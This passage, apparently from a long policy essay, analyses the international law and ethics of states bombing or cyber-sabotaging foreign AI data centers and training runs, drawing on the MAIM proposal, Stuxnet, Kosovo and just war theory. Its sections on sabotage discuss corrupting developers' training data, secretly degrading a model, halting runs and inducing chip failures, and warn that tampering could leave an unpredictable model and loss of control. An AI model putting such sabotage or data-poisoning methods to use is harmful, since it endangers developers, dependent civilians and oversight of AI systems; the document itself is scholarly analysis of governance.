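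Suppose the army's servers, the hospital systems and the AI training are all in one building. On the majority view, the army's servers could make the whole building a military objective, and destroying it would also stop the training. The coalition expects the strike to kill 10 night-shift workers and the failure of the hospital systems to kill 20 patients. The army would resume work from a backup site within a day. Thirty civilian deaths would almost certainly be excessive for such a small military gain. The coalition could not justify them by citing the model's danger, because only military advantage counts in the comparison.

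The United States and the ICRC would probably agree about that strike, because both would weigh the deaths against the military gain. They could disagree if the building was empty at night and the hospitals had good backups, because the ICRC would still weigh the destroyed hospital servers and the United States would not.

Finally, suppose the army commissioned the forbidden model and intends to use it to disable a neighbor's air defenses. The training hardware is now a military objective, although the number of chips and the size of the training run are the same as before. The advantage of destroying it might outweigh considerable civilian harm, if the coalition had a right to use force in the first place.

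### Building data centers far from cities

In their MAIM proposal, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise states to build large AI data centers in remote places, so that a strike would not devastate a city. The Intercept compares this to the American missile silos clustered in the thinly populated Upper Midwest, where they would have drawn Soviet warheads away from larger populations.

A civilian data center in a desert has the same protection as one downtown, because a remote location does not determine whether a center is a military objective. If a center is already a military objective, a remote location would make destroying it easier to justify as proportionate, because fewer bystanders would be at risk.

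The advice also fits states' existing duty under IHL to take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) note in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians during a war.

Distance from populated areas does not protect a patient whose hospital depends on a data center's servers. Yandex reported no injuries at its Kaluga and Vladimir sites, but the outages affected people in several countries. Separating military from civilian work would therefore protect civilians more than distance alone. South Korea has a dedicated data center for defense documents and plans, and Just Security reports that a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Where separation is impossible, Just Security suggests at least keeping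 military work out of centers that hold health or banking data. Moffet and Travers consider physical separation a legal duty, comparable to the ban on putting a munitions factory in a residential area.

Training runs should be the easiest work to move, because no customer is waiting for a quick answer from an unfinished model. However, a government that expected an attack might prefer to mix hospital systems into its training site, so that bombing it would kill more people. That would breach the government's duty to protect its own civilians, but the attacker would still have to weigh the harm to patients. Governments that followed the MAIM advice would make their own military AI sites easier to bomb lawfully, so few are likely to follow it unless their rivals do.

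## Cyber sabotage as an alternative to bombing

A cyberattack might stop an AI project's training run without killing anyone or requiring aircraft to cross a border. For this reason, the MAIM proposal places covert sabotage well before missile strikes. Sabotage may also avoid the legal problems of bombing, depending mostly on what it does to the target.

### When a cyber operation counts as force

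Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans force by any means, including computer code. Governments decide whether a cyber operation amounts to force by comparing its "scale and effects" with those of a conventional attack. The International Court of Justice used that test in 1986 to identify armed attacks, and governments have since extended it to force in general. There is little dispute about clear cases, such as causing a nuclear meltdown or opening a dam above a populated area. Both are American examples listed in the CyberLaw Toolkit, a public database of national positions.

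Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation that causes no physical damage can be a use of force. Italy considers it controversial to treat a mere loss of function as force, but sees an argument for doing so when essential services stop. The Netherlands does not rule out that a very serious economic effect could be enough. France would also consider who launched the operation, how far it penetrated and what it targeted. However, the drafters of the UN Charter rejected a proposal to extend its ban beyond armed force, and as of 2021 no state had called a purely disruptive operation against its own infrastructure a use of force.

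Most NATO members think only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, which trigger the right of self-defense. The United States treats any use of force as an armed attack, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. If American hackers physically wrecked a Chinese data center, the American reading of the law would therefore help China claim self-defense. China could respond with means other than a cyberattack.

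### Stuxnet

The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious code that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a *New York Times* account reprinted by D’Ascanio (2015), describes a joint American and Israeli operation that began under George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama. Neither government has admitted to it.

Participants told the *Times* that the last attacks, in the summer of 2010, temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running. The physical evidence suggests an earlier date. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) concluded from inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, just over a tenth of the peak number installed at Natanz. They thought Stuxnet was a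 reasonable explanation but could not rule out manufacturing faults. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months, though it stayed far below the machines' designed capacity.

Estimates of the delay vary just as much. The journalist David Sanger told Michigan Public (2012) that the official internal estimate was 18 months to two years. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) considers the evidence of any serious impact inconclusive and suggests that Stuxnet may even have benefited Iran on balance. Jon Lindsay, a scholar quoted by the Cato Institute, concludes that it slowed enrichment only temporarily "at best". Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. A two-year setback is hard to see in those figures, though the stock might have grown faster without the sabotage.

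Many lawyers call Stuxnet a use of force because it physically destroyed equipment, as a small bomb might have done. According to Arms Control Law's *Stuxnet an “Act of Force” Against Iran* (2013), the experts who wrote the first Tallinn Manual on cyber warfare at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated center unanimously agreed that it was a use of force. They disagreed about whether the damage was severe enough to count as an armed attack.

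No state has formally claimed that Stuxnet was a use of force. Iran had reasons to keep quiet, much as Syria did after Al Kibar. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges, and another official claimed that Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm. The silence is therefore poor evidence that governments consider such sabotage lawful.

### Intervention and sovereignty

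An operation that falls short of force can still be illegal. Under the rule of non-intervention, a state may not coerce another over matters that the other is free to decide, such as its economic system. Tampering with an election is the usual cyber example. In her 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*, Britain's Attorney General, Suella Braverman, took a broad view of coercion. She said a disruptive operation can be coercive if it deprives a state of control over such a matter, even if nobody can point to a specific decision that it forced.

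Each state is normally free to decide whether to allow advanced AI. A government that has accepted a limit by treaty has given up some of that freedom, so sabotage that merely holds it to the limit would be harder to describe as intervention. This argument does not apply to a government that never joined the treaty.

States also dispute whether interfering with computers on foreign territory is in itself an unlawful violation of sovereignty. Most think it can be. New Zealand applies a separate rule of territorial sovereignty to cyber operations, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *The Application of International Law to State Activities in Cyberspace*. Britain, the main dissenter, has held since 2018 that no such rule exists for cyber operations, and that anything short of force is unlawful only if it amounts to intervention or breaks some other established rule. The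 UK government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) repeats this view.

The United States' position is closer to Britain's than most other allies' positions are. Visek (2024), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, recalls a 2016 speech in which Brian Egan said that remote cyber operations on another state's territory are not automatically unlawful, particularly if they have little or no effect there. Most NATO members would probably treat physical damage as a breach of sovereignty and disregard negligible effects. They would judge effects in between, such as interrupting a training run for a few weeks, case by case.

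### Countermeasures

A state can sometimes justify sabotage as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act in response to another state's earlier violation. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, explains that a countermeasure must aim to make the offender stop or repair the violation, not to punish it. It must also be proportionate to the injury, reversible as far as possible, and below the threshold of force. If a treaty member broke its promise to limit training, another member might lawfully interrupt the forbidden run but could not destroy the building that housed it, whether with a missile or with code.

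The injured state must normally first ask the offender to comply. Britain says this is not always necessary, because a warning could expose secret capabilities and let the target block the operation. Dias also thinks that the existing rules leave room for covert and rapid responses. But a state that wrongly concludes that another has broken the law may be legally responsible for its own unlawful act. This is a serious risk with AI, because outsiders may be unable to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

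It may also be unclear who has been injured. A company's secret training run might not harm any particular country before the model is finished. Dias finds growing support for letting states act on behalf of a common interest, but not yet enough evidence of a right to do so. Article 42 of the UN's articles on state responsibility offers treaty members a better argument, since it treats every party as injured if a breach radically changes the position of them all. Secretly building superintelligence while everyone else held back might well qualify. The treaty's drafters could remove most of the doubt by stating that any serious breach injures every member.

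If the target state is outside the treaty, a saboteur would need to identify some other violation, such as the state's failure to prevent serious harm to its neighbors.

### "Attacking" Big Data

*"Attacking" Big Data* (Corn and Jensen, 2023), by two American law professors, is the fullest legal analysis of sabotaging a rival's AI development. It considers whether the United States could lawfully slow China's progress through cyber operations, especially by corrupting Chinese developers' training data.

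In a summary for the Lieber Institute, Corn and Jensen argue that the United States could not justify sabotaging China's AI research as self-defense, because the research is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack. In most cases the research also does not unlawfully intervene in American affairs, so there is no violation to answer with countermeasures. Any sabotage would therefore have to be lawful in its own right.

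Corn and Jensen conclude that international law would not rule out all cyber sabotage, though they do not recommend it. As with espionage, they find no rule that makes it unlawful in itself. In their view, corrupting data would probably not count as force, and whether it was coercive would depend on its intended outcome. An operation might be unlawful intervention if it was meant to dictate China's choices, but a carefully limited one might not be.

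That conclusion depends heavily on the dispute over sovereignty. On the British view, a secret operation that slows a foreign developer without coercing its government may break no rule. Most other governments could call the same operation a breach of sovereignty if its effects were serious, and an operation without serious effects would not slow China much. Thailand takes an even stricter position, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, and treats a cyber operation as wrongful even if it falls short of force.

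### Corrupting, halting or wrecking a project

If a saboteur secretly made a model perform badly, most governments would probably not call this force at first, because nothing would break. But Australia's version of the scale-and-effects test includes the indirect consequences an attacker should reasonably expect. If the saboteur knew that hospitals would use the model to choose drug doses, and patients died, the operation could look much more like an armed one.

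Halting a training run has more predictable effects. Idling a site with 100,000 chips for 30 days would waste 72 million chip-hours, worth $144 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. That is a large loss for a company but hardly the kind of national economic damage the Dutch government has in mind. The operation would probably not count as force, though many states would still consider it a violation of sovereignty. It could count as force if the saboteur cut power to a whole campus that also served banks and hospitals.

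Code that physically destroyed thousands of chips or the site's cooling equipment would resemble Stuxnet, and most lawyers would call it force. The attacker would then need the same legal justification as for an airstrike. This problem arises even in the early stages of MAIM, because *Superintelligence Strategy* includes cyberattacks that make chips fail more often among its covert measures. A few extra failures might not be detected or treated as force, but a campaign large enough to cripple a major project probably would be.

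### Deniability against deterrence

Governments have found sabotage attractive mainly because it is an option between diplomacy and war. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts that George W. Bush wanted an alternative to continuing negotiations with Iran or supporting an Israeli airstrike. In 2019 Donald Trump rejected a conventional attack on Iran, and on the same day American operators launched a cyberattack on Iranian missile-control systems instead. Some scholars believe that such operations relieve pressure that might otherwise lead to bombing.

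Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with missiles, which supports this view. But it built up its own cyber forces, and in 2012 an Iranian attack destroyed data on more than 35,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Analysts disagree about whether later attacks on American banks were revenge for Stuxnet or for sanctions. Aanonsen warns against concluding from such episodes that cyber operations are a natural substitute for force, because the result depends on the wider political conflict.

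Secrecy makes retaliation less likely, but it also makes sabotage a poor public sanction. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a developer may blame a software bug and start again, and a punishment that its government never notices will not deter that government. *Superintelligence Strategy* recognizes that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, but also notes that unpredictable training runs help conceal many cyberattacks. Once everyone expects sabotage, a government might also blame its rival for an accident.

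A coalition could announce that it will disrupt forbidden projects but keep its methods secret. If it threatened only operations below the threshold of force, it would not be threatening force under Article 2(4). But the announcement would make it harder to deny that the coalition was trying to coerce the target's government. By Corn and Jensen's reasoning, quietly slowing a project is easier to defend legally than openly pressing a state to abandon it. But sabotage has little value as a deterrent unless the coalition announces its policy.

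### The limits of sabotage

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen discusses, argues that cyber operations must trade off speed, intensity and control against one another, and that the need for secrecy makes this harder. Stuxnet took years to prepare and still spread from Natanz to computers around the world. A government that discovered a dangerous training run a month before it would finish would not have time for such preparation unless it already had access to the project's systems. The scholar Jason Healey replies that repeated operations can add up to a large effect and that states have not yet tried their most aggressive options.

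Sabotage would probably have to be repeated, because a developer that finds the problem can restart from a saved copy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether repeated sabotage is viable. It also points out that a large training run may be fairly easy to disrupt, but a small amount of further training on an existing model could be very hard to detect in time.

Corrupting a model carries a danger that bombing does not. A saboteur trying to make the model less capable might instead make it less predictable and leave most of its abilities intact. If the developer failed to notice and released it, the sabotage could cause the loss of control it was supposed to prevent. A coalition worried about safety should therefore prefer stopping a training run to tampering with the model, even though a stopped run is much easier to notice.

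Sabotage may also stop working as developers improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if leading projects became highly resistant to sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable. An attacker might also bomb the wrong data center if its rival were hiding its most advanced work.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, mutual deterrence by sabotage requires the main AI projects to be secure enough to keep their technology from criminals and other private groups, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other, but the treaty did not make either country's warheads easier to steal. An AI company that left a way in for foreign spies, by contrast, could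 lose its model to anyone else who found it.

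## Kosovo and the ethics of preventive war

A government with no legal basis for bombing a data center could still argue that bombing it was right. NATO's supporters defended its 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia this way, and many lawyers who thought the campaign illegal agreed with them. But NATO was responding to killings that had already begun. A strike on an AI project would probably come before the project had harmed anyone, so its moral justification also depends on whether preventive war can be justified, a question philosophers have written about.

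### NATO's campaign over Kosovo

Kosovo was a Serbian province with an ethnic Albanian majority. Between February 1998 and March 1999, fighting between Yugoslav forces and Albanian guerrillas drove more than 400,000 people from their homes. The UN Security Council warned of an "impending humanitarian catastrophe" but did not authorize force, and Russia was determined to veto any authorization. NATO started bombing Yugoslavia on March 24, 1999. Two days later Russia proposed a resolution calling the campaign a "flagrant violation" of the ban on force, and the Council rejected it by 12 votes to 3.

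That vote did not make the campaign legal. As Franchini and Tzanakopoulos explain in *The Kosovo Crisis*, failing to condemn an attack does not authorize it. Some members voted against the draft because it ignored Yugoslavia's own abuses.

*The Kosovo Report* (2000), by the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, gives the best-known verdict on the war, calling it "illegal but legitimate". The commission considered the war illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because diplomatic options had been exhausted and the intervention freed most of Kosovo's people from Serbian oppression.

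The commission was less impressed by how the war went. An intervention with a strong moral case can still fail to prevent the harm that justified it, as this one did. NATO had expected a short campaign, but the bombing lasted 78 days. In that time about 10,000 people died, most of them Albanians killed by Yugoslav forces, and some 863,000 fled or were expelled from Kosovo. The commission concluded that the bombing had not provoked these attacks but had created conditions that made them feasible. It also counted about 500 civilian deaths from NATO's bombs.

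### An exception or a precedent?

In *NATO, the UN and the Use of Force* (1999), the German international lawyer Bruno Simma wrote that only "a thin red line" separated NATO's action from legality. But he warned that turning such an exception into a general policy would undermine the whole system of collective security. He thought governments could limit the damage by spelling out what made the case unusual.

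Antonio Cassese, a judge at the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, argued in *Ex iniuria ius oritur* (Cassese, 1999) that NATO's breach of the UN Charter was serious and might open "a Pandora's box". He saw little to stop powerful states from ignoring the Charter again once they had learned that they could do so without punishment. But he also thought that NATO's action was morally justified and that a new legal exception might gradually develop from it.

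Cassese's exception would be narrow. It would apply only if crimes against humanity were killing hundreds or thousands of people, the Security Council was deadlocked and all peaceful means had failed. A group of states would have to act together, without opposition from most UN members, and could use force only to stop the atrocities. Cassese explicitly excluded slowly unfolding crises that diplomacy might still resolve. A few months later, he concluded that it was too early to say such a rule existed.

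Most states did not want a legal right of humanitarian intervention. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos find that only Belgium and Britain clearly claimed one in 1999, while France and Germany insisted that Kosovo was exceptional. That September, the Group of 77, which then represented 132 mostly developing countries, rejected such a right. At a UN summit in 2005, governments accepted a responsibility to protect people from atrocities but left the authorization of force to the Security Council. The Strategist's *When may states use force?* describes five widely cited tests of whether force is legitimate, including last resort and proportionality, but notes that the UN never formally endorsed them.

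Britain still claims a right to intervene on humanitarian grounds without Security Council approval, and D'Alessandra reports that support for this right has grown somewhat as the Council has become more deadlocked. But it remains a minority view, partly because governments can abuse such a right. In 2022 Russia tried to justify invading Ukraine with a baseless claim of genocide against ethnic Russians.

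The Kosovo argument is especially awkward for supporters of AI limits because it works best as a plea for leniency in a single case. The American lawyer Thomas Franck compared it to mitigating circumstances, which can reduce the penalty for breaking a law without changing the law. But a coalition that wants to deter AI projects has to announce beforehand that it will bomb any site that breaks the limit. Such an announcement would turn the exception into a policy, which Simma warned against.

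### The commission's conditions

The commission proposed 11 principles for judging future humanitarian interventions. The first three are thresholds that every legitimate intervention must meet, and the other eight help to determine how legitimate it is. A strike on an AI project could meet several of the 11.

| Principle | Could a strike on an AI project meet it? |
|---|---|
| **Threshold:** people are suffering severe and sustained abuses, or great suffering and risk because their state has failed | Almost never, because the harm is in the future and may involve no abuse |
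| **Threshold:** the overriding aim is to protect the victims | Yes, if the attackers obey the same AI limit; doubtful if they are racing to build the technology |
| **Threshold:** the method is likely to end the catastrophe quickly, protects civilians and does not punish the government | Possibly, if the project depends on one site |
| The attackers have seriously tried to find a peaceful solution | Yes |
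| If a veto blocks the Council, at least two-thirds of the coalition agree that a catastrophe is present or imminent | Possibly, but they would have to agree on when the danger begins |
| Milder measures have failed, and delay would make a catastrophe much more likely | Sanctions might fail, but the effect of delay would be hard to show |
| Several states approve the action and take part | Yes for a broad coalition; no for one state acting alone |
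| No principal UN body condemns the action | It depends on the target; the Council condemned the Osirak raid unanimously |
| The attackers follow the laws of war even more strictly than usual | No, if the data center has no military use |
| The attackers seek no territory or economic gain and leave as soon as they can | Hard to show if their own companies compete with the target |
| The attackers help the population recover | Yes, for example by paying to restore hospital systems |

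The most serious failure is at the first threshold. NATO could point to burned villages and refugees, whereas a coalition attacking a data center would have only a forecast. Supporters can reply that if the danger is extinction, it makes no sense to wait for the killing to start. The commission regretted that governments had done so little about Kosovo before 1998, but it wanted earlier diplomacy, monitors and support for nonviolent groups, and did not suggest that NATO should have bombed sooner.

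The commission's requirement that attackers follow the laws of war with special care is almost as big an obstacle, because bombing a data center with no military use would break those laws. On this point, an AI strike would have a weaker claim to legitimacy than NATO's intervention in Kosovo did.

### The plea of necessity

When Yugoslavia sued Belgium at the International Court of Justice over the bombing, Belgium pleaded necessity, among other arguments. Under Article 25 of the United Nations' articles on state responsibility, necessity can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way for a state to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the state it targets or of the international community. The Court never ruled on Belgium's plea because it found it had no jurisdiction.

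Human survival is an essential interest, but a plea of necessity would probably fail because it cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm such as the ban on aggression. Some lawyers think a raid too small to be aggression might escape this rule, but destroying a campus worth billions of dollars would be hard to fit within that exception. The International Law Commission, which drafted the articles on state responsibility, also wrote in its commentary that Article 25 does not cover the question of humanitarian intervention without the Security Council's approval.

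A state also loses the plea if it contributed to the danger. This could prevent the United States or China from using the plea if either had helped start the race that made the rival project dangerous.

Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes the plea of necessity as excusing the breach of a duty owed to a "less imperilled" state. This fits an ordinary emergency, in which one country causes a small loss abroad to avoid a large one at home. But if superintelligence would kill everyone, the population of the country hosting the AI project is in as much danger as the attacker's. The two governments would disagree about whether the danger was real, and Article 25 provides no way to settle this when each trusts its own experts.

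### Just war theory on prevention

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the most influential modern book on the morality of war. Walzer argues that a state may strike first against a "sufficient threat", but not merely because it fears a neighbor's growing power. The enemy must clearly intend harm and be actively preparing to inflict it, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. Walzer thought Israel met this standard in June 1967, when it attacked Egyptian forces that had massed near its border.

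A government that trained an AI system to disarm a rival might meet Walzer's standard, but a reckless company would not, because it does not intend to hurt anyone. Supporters of strikes could answer that intention matters mainly as evidence of what will happen, and that well-meaning engineers can still build something lethal. But Walzer also requires intent because, in his theory, states have rights like those of individuals and do not lose them just because their activities frighten other people.

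David Luban, an American philosopher of law, rejects Walzer's argument from rights but reaches a similar rule. In *Preventive War* (2004), he considers what would happen if states generally accepted a given rule about force. Allowing preventive war against any distant threat would make wars "too frequent and too routine". Two hostile neighbors could each reasonably see the other as a future danger, so each would be entitled to attack and have a reason to do so first. The general ban on striking first is therefore valuable because it prevents wars, whatever one thinks of sovereignty.

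Luban makes an exception for serious threats from rogue states, which combine a violent ideology and a record of violence with a growing ability to do harm. The philosopher Henry Shue (2005) is wary of this exception. He sees Luban's article as largely a defense of the Bush administration's strategy and asks whether that strategy made the world more dangerous. Iraq shows why the question matters, because Saddam Hussein's government fit the description of a rogue state well, but after the 2003 invasion inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons the United States had gone to war over.

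Luban's exception would not cover most dangerous AI projects, because the threat they pose is an accident. Luban (2016), a partial Russian translation of the article, also excludes threats whose gravity does not come from the target's intentional acts, since including them would justify too many wars.

Luban's reasoning might still support a separate rule for AI. If states accepted force only against training runs above a published limit, and only after repeated warnings, very few sites would qualify as targets, so the rule would not necessarily make war routine. But it would have to withstand governments that wanted to stretch it, for example to justify attacking a rival's largest data center.

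### The moral case for a strike

The moral case for bombing a dangerous AI project rests on four premises:

1. The project could kill an enormous number of people, perhaps everyone.
2. The people in danger have not agreed to take the risk.
3. Nothing short of force would stop the project in time.
4. The strike would probably prevent much more harm than it caused.

If all four premises were clearly true, the case would be very strong. Most people would want the police to break into a laboratory that was about to release a lethal virus, even if its owner sincerely believed the virus was harmless, and probably even if the police had no warrant. But a government considering a strike would rarely know that the premises were true, and would have no court to correct it if it was wrong.

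The world's population has not consented to the risk from such a project, but this supports a strike less than it seems to. Nobody asked them to accept the risk of nuclear war either, and few people think this entitles other countries to bomb American or Russian missile silos. A strike would also endanger people who had not agreed to it, including the host country's citizens and anyone caught in a wider war. Some people might die for lack of medicines that the project would have helped to develop.

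Supporters reasonably reply to the last point that if a strike delays a safe technology, people can still build it later, whereas nobody can undo extinction. That is a reason to accept some delay, but it does not establish how much killing would be justified to bring one about.

The premise that force is a last resort can be true because governments wasted their earlier chances. The commission thought diplomacy in Kosovo had its best chance before 1998, although it accepted that the options had run out by March 1999. A state that spent years racing to build superintelligence, and then found that only bombs could stop its rival, would be in a similar position. The strike might be the least bad choice left, but the attacker would share the blame for having no better one. If the attacker could still offer to stop its own project in exchange for its rival doing the same, force would not be a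 last resort.

### How sure must a government be?

People who study AI put the risk of extinction anywhere from well below 1% to almost 100%. No one has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of past failures that could settle how large the risk is, as there could be for aircraft or dams. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, treats this problem of what a government can know about a threat as part of the morality of war.

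One response is that certainty is unnecessary. A 5% chance of killing everyone would be intolerable in any other industry, and a regulator would close a power plant for far less. This is a strong argument for regulation, but a regulator acts under laws that also bind the plant's owner, can hear an appeal and does not need to kill anybody. None of this is true of force against another country, so using force should require better evidence than ordering an inspection or a temporary shutdown does.

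Britain's 2018 policy on humanitarian intervention, as D'Alessandra recounts, requires convincing evidence of extreme distress, "generally accepted by the international community as a whole". An AI coalition could adopt a similar test for evidence of danger. If the United States, China and most other governments had examined the same research and accepted strict limits on their own projects, their agreement would be meaningful evidence that the fear was reasonable, and much stronger evidence than one government's secret assessment of its main competitor.

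The drawback of this standard is that a government might discover a real danger that others refuse to recognize until it is too late. Anyone who thinks extinction is likely will find that hard to accept, but the Iraq war shows that relying on confident intelligence also gets people killed.

### Engineers and bystanders

A missile strike on chips may also kill the people who work with them. Walzer thinks an army may attack munitions workers in their factory, though not at home, because they make what soldiers need to fight. That reasoning could apply to engineers training a model for an air force, but it does not apply to those training one to design drugs.

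The philosopher Jeff McMahan instead judges war by the moral principles that govern individual self-defense. In his view, a person is liable to attack, meaning that force would not wrong them, if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. Whether they are a soldier or a civilian does not by itself determine liability.

In *War as Self-Defense*, McMahan (2004) answers several objections by the philosopher David Rodin, including that soldiers fighting a defensive war may kill enemies who are asleep or retreating, even though those enemies pose no imminent threat. Sleeping soldiers have at least joined a war, but many of the people killed in a preventive war have not yet done anything wrong, a problem McMahan takes up in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006). Leaders who are already plotting an attack may be liable, but it is much harder to show that a soldier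 who knows nothing of the plot is liable.

The best argument that AI engineers could be liable comes from another of McMahan's examples. A careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control and is about to hit a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may use lethal force against the driver, because the driver chose an activity that carries a small risk of killing people. An engineer who keeps training a model after credible warnings may be taking a larger risk with many more lives.

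The comparison is weak in other ways. The car is about to hit someone, while a half-trained model may never threaten anybody. Managers might cancel it, tests might reveal the danger, or the government might step in before it does. Many engineers believe their work is safe, and reputable experts agree with them. Some joined the company to make its models safer. Electricians and security guards have even less responsibility for what the model does.

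Even a liable person is not a legitimate target if force against that person is unnecessary. Disabling the chips is enough to stop a training run, so killing the staff is unnecessary. The coalition should therefore warn everyone to leave and strike when the building is empty, although a warning might give the company time to copy the model. For the same reason, the argument does not support attacking engineers at home or killing scientists, as Israel did in its 2025 campaign against Iran. Violence by private individuals is even harder to justify on this argument.

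Bystanders are not liable on any of these theories. If a patient dies because the strike destroyed a hospital's computer systems, the attackers can only argue that they chose the lesser evil. They might add that the patient was in danger from the AI and so stood to benefit from the strike. That argument works only if the danger was real, and the patient's family would be entitled to ask the attackers for their evidence.

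### A larger war

A strike could start a war between major powers that killed far more people than the strike itself. Suppose bombing a project would reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, this would save 80 million lives on average. Suppose also that the strike had a 5% chance of causing a nuclear war that killed a billion people, which would be an average loss of 50 million lives. The strike would be worth the risk on these figures.

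But if competing projects continued, the strike might reduce the chance of extinction by only half a percentage point. It would then save 40 million lives on average and do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate these probabilities accurately enough to tell the two cases apart.

Some philosophers would also count the people who might live in the future. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, so even a tiny reduction in its probability could outweigh the harm of a terrible war. But the same reasoning would justify almost any attack that somebody thought might slightly reduce the risk. A nuclear war could also damage civilization for centuries, or leave frightened governments racing to build AI with less care. Counting future people therefore raises the stakes of both attacking and holding back, but doesn't show which is safer.

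The attacker would share responsibility for a wider war, because it would have known that retaliation was possible and accepted that risk on behalf of people in many countries. Supporters may object that the responsibility would lie with the government that retaliated. That government would bear much of the blame, especially if it answered a conventional raid with nuclear weapons.

### If every state may decide

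A moral rule that lets one state act on its own estimate of a threat must let others do the same. Suppose 20 governments can bomb a harmless project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is about to cause a catastrophe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them will attack is about 64%. Real governments share intelligence and influence one another, so their mistakes would overlap and the chance would be lower. But a single mistaken government could still attack, even if the other 19 were right.

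Requiring several states to agree would prevent most of these errors, though it would also block some justified strikes. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a more elaborate safeguard in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). A state that wanted to use preventive force would first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial investigation after it acted. If the investigators found that the state had misrepresented or misjudged the threat, it would face penalties such as compensation. If the Council refused to act, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies.

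One critic of Buchanan and Keohane's proposal would let individual states resume preventive war only if the UN Security Council proved wholly ineffective, and denied that it had. Another critic, Lango, notes that Buchanan and Keohane rely on traditional just war principles without considering how to formulate them for preventive force. A coalition of democracies would also exclude China, and an agreement to limit AI would have little chance of working without China.

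The proposal would still be better than letting each government judge its own case. A state that might have to pay billions of dollars for a wrongly destroyed campus would have a good reason to check its evidence. The risk of paying would not deter a government convinced that everyone was about to die, but it might stop one that mainly wanted to hurt a competitor.

The later investigation would be harder for AI than for ordinary weapons. Inspectors could search Iraq after the invasion and report that the stockpiles did not exist, but nobody could find out what an unfinished model would have done after a successful strike on its data center. Investigators could still establish whether the training run had exceeded the limit, whether the owners had ignored warnings and whether the attackers had rejected a peaceful offer. A workable system would have to judge attackers on those facts, so it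 would sometimes clear a state that had bombed a harmless project.

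## What makes a threat to strike believable

A threat to bomb a data center is credible if the target government believes it will be carried out. The threatening government's real intentions matter less. According to *Credibility Matters*, a study by the Washington defense think tank CSBA, Henry Kissinger thought that a bluff the enemy takes seriously is more useful than a serious threat the enemy takes for a bluff.

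A threat to strike is credible only if the country making it can carry it out and appears willing to. Even a country with a huge air force can appear unwilling. Legality is a separate question. A lawful threat can be empty, and the American threats against Iran in February 2026 were serious even though Just Security considered them unlawful.

### Why anyone believes a threat

*The Art of Commitment*, by the American economist Thomas Schelling, is the best-known account of the problem. It divides threats into those that are persuasive in themselves, those that someone has to make persuasive, and those that are "bound to look like bluffs". In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026), Schelling recalls hearing French people doubt that American troops would defend France, though nobody doubted that the same troops would defend California. A threat to bomb a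 foreign company's computers, to prevent a disaster that may never happen, is harder to believe than a threat to fight for either place.

Schelling's solution was commitment, which means deliberately giving up the freedom to back down. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he argues that power over an adversary may depend on "the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridges behind it has to fight, and its enemy knows this. A coalition enforcing AI limits could write its response into a treaty, move missiles within range and have each leader repeat the promise in public. These steps would make retreat embarrassing but still possible. Only an automatic strike would remove the choice, and few governments would let a computer start a war when it detected computation above the limit.

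A threat also has to come with an assurance. Schelling explains in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the victim may need to know that giving in will prevent the violence. A government that expects to be bombed whether or not it stops training has no reason to stop.

A public threat may also be believable because backing down would hurt the leader politically. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers "audience costs" at home, which grow as the public confrontation continues. Leaders who are bluffing therefore tend to back down early, so an opponent can infer that one who keeps escalating in public is probably willing to fight.

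There is little evidence that the prospect of being punished at home for backing down from a public threat often decides what leaders do in real crises. Leaders usually avoid unambiguous public commitments, and voters tend to care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier speech. Authoritarian leaders can face this punishment too, if their colleagues are powerful enough to impose it.

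Daryl Press, another political scientist, doubts that past promises matter much. *What causes credibility?* uses American and British archives to study how officials judged Soviet threats during the Berlin and Cuba crises of 1958 to 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down, yet its credibility grew. Officials worried constantly about their own country's reputation, but they judged Soviet threats by the current balance of power and what was at stake. *The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) finds the same pattern in Germany in the 1930s. German leaders took British and French threats seriously while those countries were militarily stronger, and stopped doing so once Germany had the advantage.

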